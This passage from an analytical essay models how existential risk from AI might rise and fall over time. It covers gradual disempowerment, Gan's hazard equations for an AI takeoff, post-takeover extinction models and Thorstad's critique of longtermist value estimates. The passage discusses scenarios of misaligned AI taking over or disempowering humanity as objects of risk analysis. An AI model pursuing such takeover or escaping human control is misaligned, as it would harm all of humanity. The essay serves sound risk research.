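In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their position eroding tend to fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers won rules on the use of AI by striking in 2023. Such resistance works like maintenance, because it repairs some of the damage before the next shock. If people repair society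 as fast as AI damages it, the hazard doesn't rise.

This is a fair criticism of a story in which society slides towards disaster without much opposition, although Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for local recoveries. But resistance has drawbacks too. Jedlička notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects that conflict over AI could be one of the largest disruptions. Such conflict could slow the wear while making severe shocks more frequent, in which case the hazard might rise or fall.

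Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, a decay in human influence that needs no final shock. Companies, states and cultures have depended on human work and participation, which gives them some reason to serve human interests. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in others. A government that can run its economy and police with AI needs its citizens' consent less.

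Of the two candidates, gradual disempowerment is the closer match to wear-out, because it could happen to a world that had already avoided an AI takeover, even if the AI systems did roughly what their operators wanted throughout. A solder joint weakening from fatigue works normally until near the end. Similarly, a world could go for decades without an alarming incident while people gradually lost the ability to change course.

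*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people, rather than with everyone losing it. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The author guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

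The same essay argues that a slow process leaves time to respond. An AI takeover might be obvious only once it was too late to stop, but gradual disempowerment would become easier to understand as it unfolded, and people could use powerful AI to help reverse it. Engineers handle wear-out similarly, by inspecting parts and replacing them before they break.

This reply is a strong reason to doubt that literally everyone would lose power, but a weaker reason to think the hazard would stay low. Permanent rule by a small group of owners could be a lasting dystopia, which also counts as an existential catastrophe, so concentration of power could also produce the bathtub's right-hand wall. The response would also have to come from governments and publics whose influence, on this account, is already fading. The essay describes a version of this account that its author found more convincing than expected.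 In it, about twenty AI companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control.

Nobody in this debate offers a rate at which annual risk would rise on the right side of the curve, and without one we can't say whether that side exists. But even a slow rise could matter. In the worked example, an increase in annual risk of 0.0002 percentage points each year cut the chance of surviving a thousand years from 67% to 25%.

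### One civilisation and no replacement

A bathtub curve usually describes many units, and a large enough group of societies can show a similar pattern. According to *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, agrarian civilisations that had reached a certain age had a good chance of continuing. That could mean civilisations strengthen as they mature, or that the fragile ones collapsed early.

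There is only one global civilisation, so its hazard can't fall because the weakest members of a sample drop out. It falls only if something about the civilisation or its surroundings changes. In this respect, civilisation is more like the Swedish loading machine that Arnold and colleagues describe. But that machine broke down many times and its mechanics could learn from every breakdown, whereas nobody could study an existential catastrophe afterwards.

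People can still learn from smaller accidents if they have the same causes as the fatal one. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out a limit to this approach. The risk from an ordinary hazard depends on how severe and common it is, how exposed and vulnerable people are to it, and how well they can cope afterwards. A driver can slow down, choose a safer road or wear a seat belt, and can often recover from a crash. People cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, so all the safety has to come from the other factors. The paper concludes that systems that create existential risk need ever more "nines" of reliability (three nines is 99.9% and four nines is 99.99%).

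The closest thing to repairing a machine would be recovering from a partial collapse, which might bring back an early danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but the survivors would largely have to go through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous advances in biology again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. Making a machine as good as new has the same drawback when new machines fail more often than old ones.

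### A machine that engineers redesign while it runs

A bathtub curve also assumes that the thing getting older stays the same. AI developers keep replacing their models, and each new model could bring early failures of its own.

Software engineers have long had to adjust the curve for this. *The Probabilistic Bounds on the Feasibility of the Defect Prediction Models* (2023) presents a revised bathtub curve for software, in which the hazard fluctuates with every upgrade. Electronic Design, an engineering magazine, attributes the high failure rate after a first release to customers using the product in ways its makers did not foresee. Aviation Week describes a "worn sawtooth curve" for aircraft software, in which each release causes a new spike of problems, hopefully smaller than the last. Even *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* ends up with several overlapping bathtubs instead of one.

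Some of the fall after each spike may come from users changing their behaviour. *Reliability Growth in Software Products* (Jalote and Murphy, 2004), a paper from Microsoft, reports that the failure rate users experience falls over time even if nobody fixes the bugs. Presumably people learn which actions cause trouble and avoid them. A society could adapt to an AI model in the same way, through better habits and defences, but the next model might make some of that learning useless.

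The long-run risk from the spikes depends on how quickly they shrink. Suppose the first generation of powerful AI adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard, which is about a 5% chance of catastrophe. If each later generation adds 10% less than the one before, the total over all generations is 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, and the chance of surviving them all is 61%. If the contribution never shrinks, the total reaches 1.0 after 20 generations, and the chance of surviving that long is 37%. The table shows two other cases.

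| What each generation adds | Survival after 10 generations | After 20 | After 100 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, falling by a tenth each time | 72% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| 0.05 divided by the generation's number | 86% | 84% | 77% | 0 |
| 0.05 every time | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 0.05, growing by a tenth each time | 45% | 6% | practically 0 | 0 |

The second row has an infinite total, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Yet it remains safer than the first row for more than 12,000 generations, which is over twice the length of recorded history at one generation a year. A finite total is the right test for surviving forever, but a steep fall in the first few generations matters more over any period people can plan for.

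It is not obvious which row describes AI. The spikes in aircraft software shrink partly because engineers keep correcting much the same product. Each new generation of AI is meant to be more capable than the last, so each failure could do more damage, and the generation could add more hazard even if it failed less often. Evidence that developers fix known faults quickly would therefore not rule out the bottom row.

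Counting by generation also changes the effect of speed. The economist Charles Jones models risky technology as Russian roulette, in which each advance is another pull of the trigger. This is a pure step hazard, so the pace of play makes no difference to the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this as a special case of a more general rule. If the hazard rate grows as the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), and nobody changes safety policy in response, then the total hazard over a given stretch of progress is proportional to

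speed^(ζ − 1)

Jones's model is the case ζ = 1. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, which in the first row of the table would raise it from 0.5 to 1.0 and cut survival from 61% to 37%. With ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed would lower the total to 0.35 and raise survival to 70%. A value above 1 seems plausible for AI if a faster pace means developers must test several new models at once with the same staff. A value below 1 would require several advances made together to be less dangerous than the same advances made one after another.

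Stopping development has a different effect from slowing it, because later generations never arrive. If developers stopped after five generations that each added 0.05 to the cumulative hazard, the total would be 0.25 and the probability of survival would be 78%, as long as the models already in use added no more hazard.

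## How hazard rises during the transition in explicit models

The AI transition has no failure records like those kept for hard drives, so economists have calculated hazard curves from assumptions about how the danger arises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Li Gan of Texas A&M University, does this for the takeoff period, which ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan's hazard rate starts at about half a percent a month, is more than 250 times as high 18 months later, and is still rising when the period ends. The fall predicted by the time of perils hypothesis is only an assumption in the model.

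### The hazard equation

Gan's hazard rate, λ, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × exp(−S)

where F is the capability of the strongest AI model, the pace is how much F rises per month, and S is safety knowledge (not survival, as in the earlier formulas). F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. No benchmark corresponds to the values in between.

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month from the model in use, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Both rise with F, because a stronger model is more likely to end up with unintended goals and would be harder to contain.

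Safety knowledge S lowers both hazards in the same proportion. It includes methods for giving models the intended goals, inspecting their internals and testing them. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both hazards. In the baseline, what researchers learn from an early model applies fully to every later one.

At full speed, the company in the model puts half its computing power into research on stronger AI models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it. Stronger AI models also speed up this research, so that after 18 months it runs ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power. Together these effects raise the pace 28-fold over the 18 months.

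Safety knowledge grows much more steadily, by 0.086 a month, and each month's growth cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. If the company moved all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, safety knowledge would grow only 2.7 times as fast.

### What slower development changes

Suppose a model in use carries a state hazard of 0.02 a month, and each unit of capability gained adds a step hazard of 0.1. A company that raises capability by 0.1 units in half a month adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 in state hazard and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in step hazard. If it takes a whole month instead, the total state hazard doubles to 0.02 and the step hazard is still 0.01.

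The same holds for the whole takeoff. Without any safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F)/pace dF + ∫ k(F) dF

with both integrals running from F = 0 to F = 1. Since 1/pace is the time spent per unit of capability, the speed of development affects only the state hazard.

Delay can therefore reduce total hazard only by giving safety knowledge time to grow. In the example, the extra half month adds 0.043 to S, which cuts the remaining hazard by about 4%. That outweighs the extra 0.01 of state hazard if the remaining hazard is more than about 0.24.

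The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan tests a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and gives safety research 25%, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. If safety research is as productive as the baseline assumes, the rule cuts the probability to about 16%.

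Pausing is a partial exception, because a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps accumulating during the pause, so the company later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels of capability. This result requires step hazard to be exactly proportional to speed, the ζ = 1 case of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's rule. With a higher ζ, the faster catch-up could add more danger than the pause removed.

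Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attributes the fast pace to competition. A company that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better chance at the commercial prize but bears only part of the added danger. In this version, three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months. A common limit chosen for their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, because safety knowledge would have more time to build up.

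Companies can also add to S without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a shift of computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, that leaves the dates of all capability gains unchanged. This cuts the probability from 75% to 51%, with a moderate loss to customers.

### From 0.0047 to 1.20 a month

Putting Gan's parameters into the model's formulas gives the full-speed path to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 75%:

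| Month | Capability F | Hazard rate per month | Cumulative hazard so far | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 75% |

Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, and nearly half in the last month. The hazard takes about six months to double at the start, but only about 13 days at the end. A constant hazard of 1.20 a month would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month.

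By month 18, safety research has cut the hazard even on this path to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, 5.6 a month. The hazard still rises because the danger grows faster than safety knowledge does.

The steepness comes from two assumptions. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability scale, which makes the hazard per unit of capability grow ninefold. The pace of capability growth also rises 28-fold, so the company covers that upper half in the last three months. Multiplying 9 by 28 gives the roughly 250-fold rise in hazard. If every unit of capability were equally dangerous, the hazard would rise only 28-fold, but half of the danger would still fall in the last three months.

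A longer takeoff flattens the curve only modestly. Gan also works through a 36-month version with the same 75% total risk. The same formulas give a final hazard of 0.88 a month instead of 1.20, with three quarters of the danger coming in the last four months.

The hazard can fall for a while if the company stops developing stronger models. In one of Gan's policies, the company spends the first year on safety research alone and then follows the original development path a year late. In Gan's example, safety research is about 70% as productive as in the baseline. The hazard falls by 86% during the first year, doubles when development resumes, and then rises about 75-fold to its highest level at the end. The policy works well, with an 8% probability of catastrophe. But someone watching the hazard during the first year would correctly see it fall steeply while nearly all of the danger was still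 to come.

### Whose numbers these are

Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. The group attributes the numbers to imaginary risk assessors to illustrate how a limit on risk might work. It says it is "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and gives the figures "for the sake of example".

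In that illustration, 75% is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which would permanently disempower humanity and might cause extinction. With a limit on risk, the assessors put the chance at about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. These two figures are consistent if the period still lasts 18 months. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives 0.95% a month per company. If the limit stretched the period to 30 months, the average would be nearer 0.6% a month per company.

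The page has no month-by-month curve, only a statement that the early stages of the takeoff might be less risky than the later ones. Gan supplied the rest. The page also notes that the moment of an irreversible takeover is hard to define. It could be dated as early as when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or as late as when more than a billion people are dead. The choice of marker would shift the whole hazard curve earlier or later.

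Gan derives even the productivity of safety research from the illustration, not from experiments. Gan treats the drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and solves for the rate of learning that would produce it. A year of learning at 0.086 a month multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which reduces cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% probability.

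Gan cites two forecasts that are much lower. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Answers varied widely, and for one version of the question the mean was 19% and the median 10%.

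The 75% applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens, while the survey and Samotsvety's forecast also cover futures in which AI develops slowly or under tight control. Someone could therefore accept the 75% and still put the overall risk far lower.

A lower figure scales down Gan's curve without changing its shape. At 25%, every hazard is about a fifth as large, so the final rate is 0.25 a month, still about 250 times the starting rate.

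### What follows month 18

Gan counts danger only during the takeoff and assumes that it ends when the takeoff is complete, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. The hazard therefore rises to a peak of 1.20 a month at the end of the takeoff and then drops straight to zero.

Gan relaxes this assumption in two of the ten variants of the model. When development stops, the step hazard disappears, which halves the rate to 0.60 a month. The state hazard of the finished AI remains and then shrinks at a continuous rate of 8.6% a month as safety knowledge keeps growing. The total still to come is the starting rate divided by the rate of decline:

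0.598 / 0.0861 ≈ 6.95

This is five times the cumulative hazard of the takeoff itself. Adding it to the original 1.386 gives a total of 8.34 and a survival probability of about 1 in 4,200. In Gan's milder variant, the hazard after completion starts at 6.7% of that level. This adds 0.46 to the original 1.386 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 84%.

The table repeats the calculation for the lower forecasts, scaling every hazard down in proportion:

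| Catastrophe during the takeoff | Total if danger then starts at 6.7% of the final state hazard | Total if danger then starts at the full final state hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 25% | 32% | 82% |
| 10% | 13% | 47% |
| 5% | 7% | 27% |

These totals are calculated from Gan's parameters, and Gan does not report them. Gan's own versions scale all the hazards down until the takeoff and its aftermath together give 75%. If the full state hazard continues, the takeoff then accounts for a probability of only about 21%, and most of the danger comes later.

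The right treatment depends on whether the 75% covers only the 18 months or also the period afterwards. The AI Futures Project wrote that a full-speed takeoff "would incur" this risk, which Gan reads as risk during the 18 months. If that is correct, any later risk is additional. If the figure also includes later takeovers, Gan's rescaled version is better. The 99.98% is a poor forecast under either reading, but it is useful for showing how much the baseline depends on its last assumption.

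The unscaled version with the full state hazard has the shape that the time of perils hypothesis predicts. The hazard rate halves immediately when development stops, then halves every eight months, and is below 0.01% a year after about 11 years. The world would then be very safe, but almost nobody would be alive because the rate started so high and took too long to fall.

In this version, even if the company moved all its computing power into safety research after completion, so that the hazard halved every three months instead of every eight, the probability of catastrophe would still be 98%. The hazard would have to halve about every seven weeks to keep the danger after completion no larger than the danger before it.

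The assumption about what follows month 18 also affects when to pause. In Gan's baseline, a pause at the usual level of safety research stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. By month 17, waiting adds about 0.18 of state hazard a month, while a month of learning removes 8.3% of the 0.66 of hazard still ahead, or about 0.05. Finishing sooner is then safer, because the baseline assumes that the finish is safe. If the full state hazard continues after month 18, the hazard ahead is 7.6, and a month of learning removes about 0.63, more than waiting adds. In the milder variant, it removes about 0.09, so a late pause still does more harm than good.

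The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff, when the risk is higher and smarter AI systems can help with safety work. This conflicts with Gan's baseline, in which a month of delay is worth more early than late. Delaying late makes more sense if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if completing the takeoff does not end the danger.

### Danger that grows with wealth

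*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models the period after AI has taken over the world's main decisions. The takeover could be peaceful, as people might hand over control because AI runs things more efficiently. In the model, the hazard is zero if the AI's goals match human interests and keep adapting to new information, and extinction is immediate if the AI never cared about people.

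Risk mounts in a case between these two, where the AI starts with good goals but cannot revise them. It pursues economic growth and misses the side effects, which might include a greater chance of nuclear war or the release of a lethal bioweapon, as well as harm to physical health from pollution and to mental health from a loss of purpose. Growiec and Prettner connect this case with Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to catastrophe and with gradual disempowerment.

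One version makes the hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, the hazard after t years is εgt, where ε sets how strongly wealth increases danger. The hazard rises in a straight line, which is a Weibull hazard with a shape of 2, the kind that engineers use for wear-out. Extinction is certain in the end, and the average time until it happens is

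√(π / (2εg))

With ε = 0.001 and growth of 30% a year, the hazard rises by 0.03 percentage points each year, and humanity lasts 72 years on average. With growth of 5% a year, it lasts 177 years.

Faster growth shortens the future in this model but lowers the chance of extinction before reaching any given level of wealth. At 30% annual growth, consumption rises a thousandfold in 23 years, with an 8% chance of extinction during that time. At 5%, the same increase takes 138 years, with a 38% chance. The danger is a pure state hazard, so spending less time at each level reduces exposure, as it does in Gan's equation when safety research has no effect.

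In a milder version, the hazard levels off at an upper limit. With the paper's setting for how quickly it does so, and consumption growing at 30% a year from a starting value of 1, the hazard stays below a tenth of the limit for 25 years, so the early decades would look very safe. It then reaches nine tenths of the limit within about another ten years. Extinction is still certain eventually, but a low enough limit could put it far off. In one of their middle cases, Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for humanity should accept AI rule only if the limit is below 0.009% a year, a rate at which humanity would last about 11,000 years on average.

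Growiec and Prettner have no measurements of ε or of the upper limit. They solve for the values at which AI rule would be barely worth accepting, so their curves show the consequences of an assumed link between wealth and danger.

Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI that could revise its goals would notice the growing danger and spend more on safety, so the hazard would rise and then fall. The hazard follows the same pattern in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where people choose to spend more on safety.

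## How much of the value of reducing risk depends on a later fall

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century would be the same whether or not the risk falls afterwards. Gan's model likewise reaches 75% for the takeoff while assuming that no danger follows it. The later risk matters much more for the value of preventing a catastrophe now. Preventing one saves the people alive today and whatever future humanity would have, which is probably short if the risk stays high.

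Longtermists hold, roughly, that the best thing people can do today is benefit their far-future descendants, and many of them think reducing existential risk is the best way to do that. Thorstad's models show how much this argument depends on risk falling later. The models use the same ethical assumptions as most longtermists, that value adds up across people and centuries and that a 1% chance of something is worth 1% as much as having it for certain.

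### If the risk never falls

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

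Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. A world that survives it gets 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. The cut is therefore worth

f r × v/r = f v

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the survivors can expect 5 centuries, so the expected gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but the survivors can expect 50 centuries, so the expected gain is the same.

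In this model, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is, though many people would expect it to be worth more when the risk is higher. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%.

Longer-lasting measures help less than one might think. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth N centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five ninths of a century, and even cutting it by nine tenths is worth only 45 centuries.

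Half a century of life for billions of people is still worth a great deal, and some safety measures may be cheap enough to justify for a much smaller benefit. Trammell defends an argument of this kind in the discussion of Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The argument, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as a donation to the best global health charity does in the short term, even on fairly low estimates of the future's value. Another participant objects that a high near-term risk from AI would shrink this benefit, since a world that avoids an asteroid might not last much longer anyway.

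The constant-risk model undermines the claim that almost any reduction in existential risk has astronomical value. Lowering this century's risk by one part in a trillion would be worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

### If the risk falls after N centuries

Thorstad's second model adds the time of perils. The risk is r for N centuries and then drops for good to the post-peril risk, r_l. A world that has reached safety has a future worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

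f v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe

The first term is the value gained during the perilous period, and it cannot exceed f v. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century (f r), times the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period, times the value of the safe future. Any very large value must come from the second term.

The table gives the value of a 10% cut, in centuries, when the risk during the perilous period is 20% a century:

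| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

One sentence in Thorstad's 2022 paper gives the value as 160 centuries for a two-century period of peril and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, and it remains in the accepted draft of the later version, *High risk, low reward*. The formula and table in both versions give 16 centuries for those inputs, and 160 is the value for a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

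Without a later fall in risk, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1%, the fall accounts for more than 99% of the cut's value. This century's risk is 20% in both cases.

Thorstad concludes from the model that reducing risk is very valuable only if the perilous period is short and the post-peril risk, r_l, is very low. The period must be short because each further century at 20% risk cuts the second term by a fifth, so the term halves about every three centuries. The later risk must be very low because the safe future is worth about 1/r_l centuries.

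*High risk, low reward* illustrates the first condition with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if they survive it. It makes sense for this person to give up a lot to survive the weekend. If the same daily danger lasted a year, death would be practically certain, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

The AI version of the hypothesis meets the first condition easily, since it puts the peak within a few years or decades. With N = 1, the formula shrinks to

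f v × r/r_l

If risk later falls, a cut in today's risk is worth its value under constant risk multiplied by the ratio of the risk before the fall to the risk after it. A higher risk today makes the cut more valuable, as most people would expect, but only if the later risk stays low. If risk falls from 20% to 0.1%, the ratio is 200 and a 10% cut is worth 20 centuries.

### How low and how steady the later risk must be

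A post-peril risk of 1% a century is about 0.01% a year. A hazard of that size looked fairly safe even over a thousand years in the earlier example of a world after the AI transition, but in Thorstad's table it makes a 10% cut in risk worth no more than 1.6 centuries. The table's bottom row assumes a total risk of 0.01% a century. Ord estimates natural risks alone at 1 in 10,000 a century, which is the same figure, so the total could be that low only if people created no risk at all.

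Reducing risk this century has a large value only if other risks fall along with AI risk. If the 10 percentage points that Ord attributes to unaligned AI vanished for good after this century and everything else stayed the same, the post-peril risk would be about 7% a century. A 10% cut in this century's total risk would then be worth 0.25 centuries, compared with 0.1 if no risk fell. The value of reducing risk therefore depends heavily on whether a safe AI could also prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

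The risk must also stay down. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) points out that very high estimates of the future's value often assume a low risk "with no exceptions" for a million or a billion years. Suppose the post-peril risk is 0.01% a century, except that every hundredth century is as dangerous as the present one. The expected future after the peril then shrinks from about 10,000 centuries to about 480, and the value of a 10% cut in risk drops from 160 centuries to less than 8.

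Assuming a constant risk after the perilous period may also be too pessimistic. In Ord's example from the first section, the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century. Over a billion years, a 10% cut in risk made two centuries before such a future begins would be worth about 145,000 centuries. If the risk instead stayed at 1%, the same cut would be worth 1.6 centuries. The size of the first drop therefore matters less than whether the risk keeps falling afterwards.

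### Growing value and one-off dangers

Future centuries may be worth more than this one if they contain more people or better lives. Thorstad tests this by letting the value of a century grow with its number. In linear growth, the tenth century is worth 10 times as much as the first, in quadratic growth 100 times and in cubic growth 1,000 times. The table gives the value of a 10% cut, in present centuries, when the risk never falls:

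| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 75 million |

Growth raises the value of the cut in every case, but at a 20% risk humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit much from it. Adding growth therefore makes the argument depend even more on a low later risk. If the fall comes after one century and value grows linearly, the value of the cut is proportional to 1/r_l², where r_l is the later risk, so dividing that risk by ten makes the cut a hundred times as valuable.

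Space settlement could produce cubic growth, because a civilisation that expands in every direction at a steady speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of this, in which settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, reducing existential risk is better than a near-term alternative only if the risk is below about 1.34% a century. If the settlers need 1,000 years on each planet before they move on, the limit is about 0.145%.

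Exponential growth could make reducing risk very valuable even without a later fall in risk, because the value of the future is infinite if growth keeps outpacing risk. Thorstad finds this implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

Another reply is that risk per century is the wrong unit for AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a constant annual discount suits state hazards but not the step hazard of creating superintelligence, a point it credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt.

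Treating a one-time risk as a constant one can greatly change the estimated chance of long-term survival. Suppose a transition to superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction, there is no other danger, and each century has a 10% chance of being the one in which the transition happens. The risk this century is then 2%, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving for good. If the 2% were instead a constant rate per century, extinction would eventually be certain, after an average of 50 centuries.

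For dangers of this kind, N should count dangerous steps instead of centuries. A transition that happens only once does not compound the way ten centuries at 20% risk each would, even if it might take ten centuries to arrive. But if each new generation of AI is another dangerous step, N could be large even within a few years. The second condition is the same whether N counts steps or centuries, because reducing the one-off danger is worth so much effort only if little danger remains afterwards. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts that some danger might remain, unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over any rivals.

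### Whether a small chance of the fall is enough

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. To rule out high expected stakes, a critic would have to show that the most favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely.

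The numbers in Thorstad's table support this. A 1% credence in the case worth 160 centuries adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of the cut, while a 99% credence in constant risk adds about 0.1. Someone who is almost sure that the risk will never fall should therefore value the cut mainly for the small chance that it will. The two contributions are equal when the credence in the favourable case is about 1 in 1,600. If the post-peril risk is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, that credence has to be ten times as high, or about 1 in 160.

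Thorstad calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He answers first that anyone can name scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10^−100, and he thinks the right response is to argue that it is implausible rather than name an equally silly scenario on the other side. Giving the time of perils hypothesis a 1% probability likewise requires an argument.

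Thorstad adds that strong versions of the claim that risk will peak and then fall combine several bold claims: risk is very high now, will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Most detailed claims about the far future have tiny probabilities, if only because each has countless alternatives and at most one of them can be true. He doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, and finds it equally unclear whether it deserves 10^−5 or 10^−15.

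Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. He found the carols scenario far less credible than the time of perils, and noted that the original paper called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive", which doesn't show that its probability is negligible. Another commenter suggested that the real dispute is whether the credence should be very low, say, below 1 in 10,000.

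Yetter-Chappell is right that a weak case for the fall is no reason to leave it out of the calculation. But the result then depends on both the credence in the fall and the size of the future. At a credence of 1 in 10,000, the case worth 160 centuries adds only 0.016 centuries, while the case worth 145,000 centuries adds 14.5.

Thorstad also answers that longtermists have to make this move many times. He calls his approach "shedding zeroes". Each objection removes some orders of magnitude from the value of reducing existential risk, and several together might remove them all, though none would alone. Uncertainty about the time of perils is one such objection. Another is that the value might not add up as the models assume, for example because people have stronger duties to those already alive. A third is that some theories of rational choice ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician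 Émile Borel suggested ignoring those of around one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a limit of 5 × 10^−16.

The estimated value of reducing risk also falls if the future population is smaller than assumed. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* contrasts MacAskill's projection of 50 million billion future people with an estimate by the demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears of at most 30 billion. MacAskill's figure reflects how many people the available resources could support, while Geruso and Spears assume that low birth rates continue. His figure is about 1.7 million times theirs.

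Suppose a longtermist thinks reducing existential risk is a trillion times better than the best alternative. A 1 in 1,000 credence that risk will later fall divides that advantage by a thousand, the lower population estimate divides it by a million, and a 1 in 1,000 credence in the ethical theory behind the estimate divides it by another thousand, which leaves the two options about equally good.

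This is a serious argument, but a discount should weight the optimistic and pessimistic estimates by their credences rather than replace one with the other. A 1% credence in MacAskill's population and a 99% credence in the lower one still give an expected population of 500 trillion, so the discount is a factor of 100 instead of 1.7 million. Yetter-Chappell's logic applies to every discount, so each one reduces the estimate by many orders of magnitude only if the credence in the favourable case is very low.

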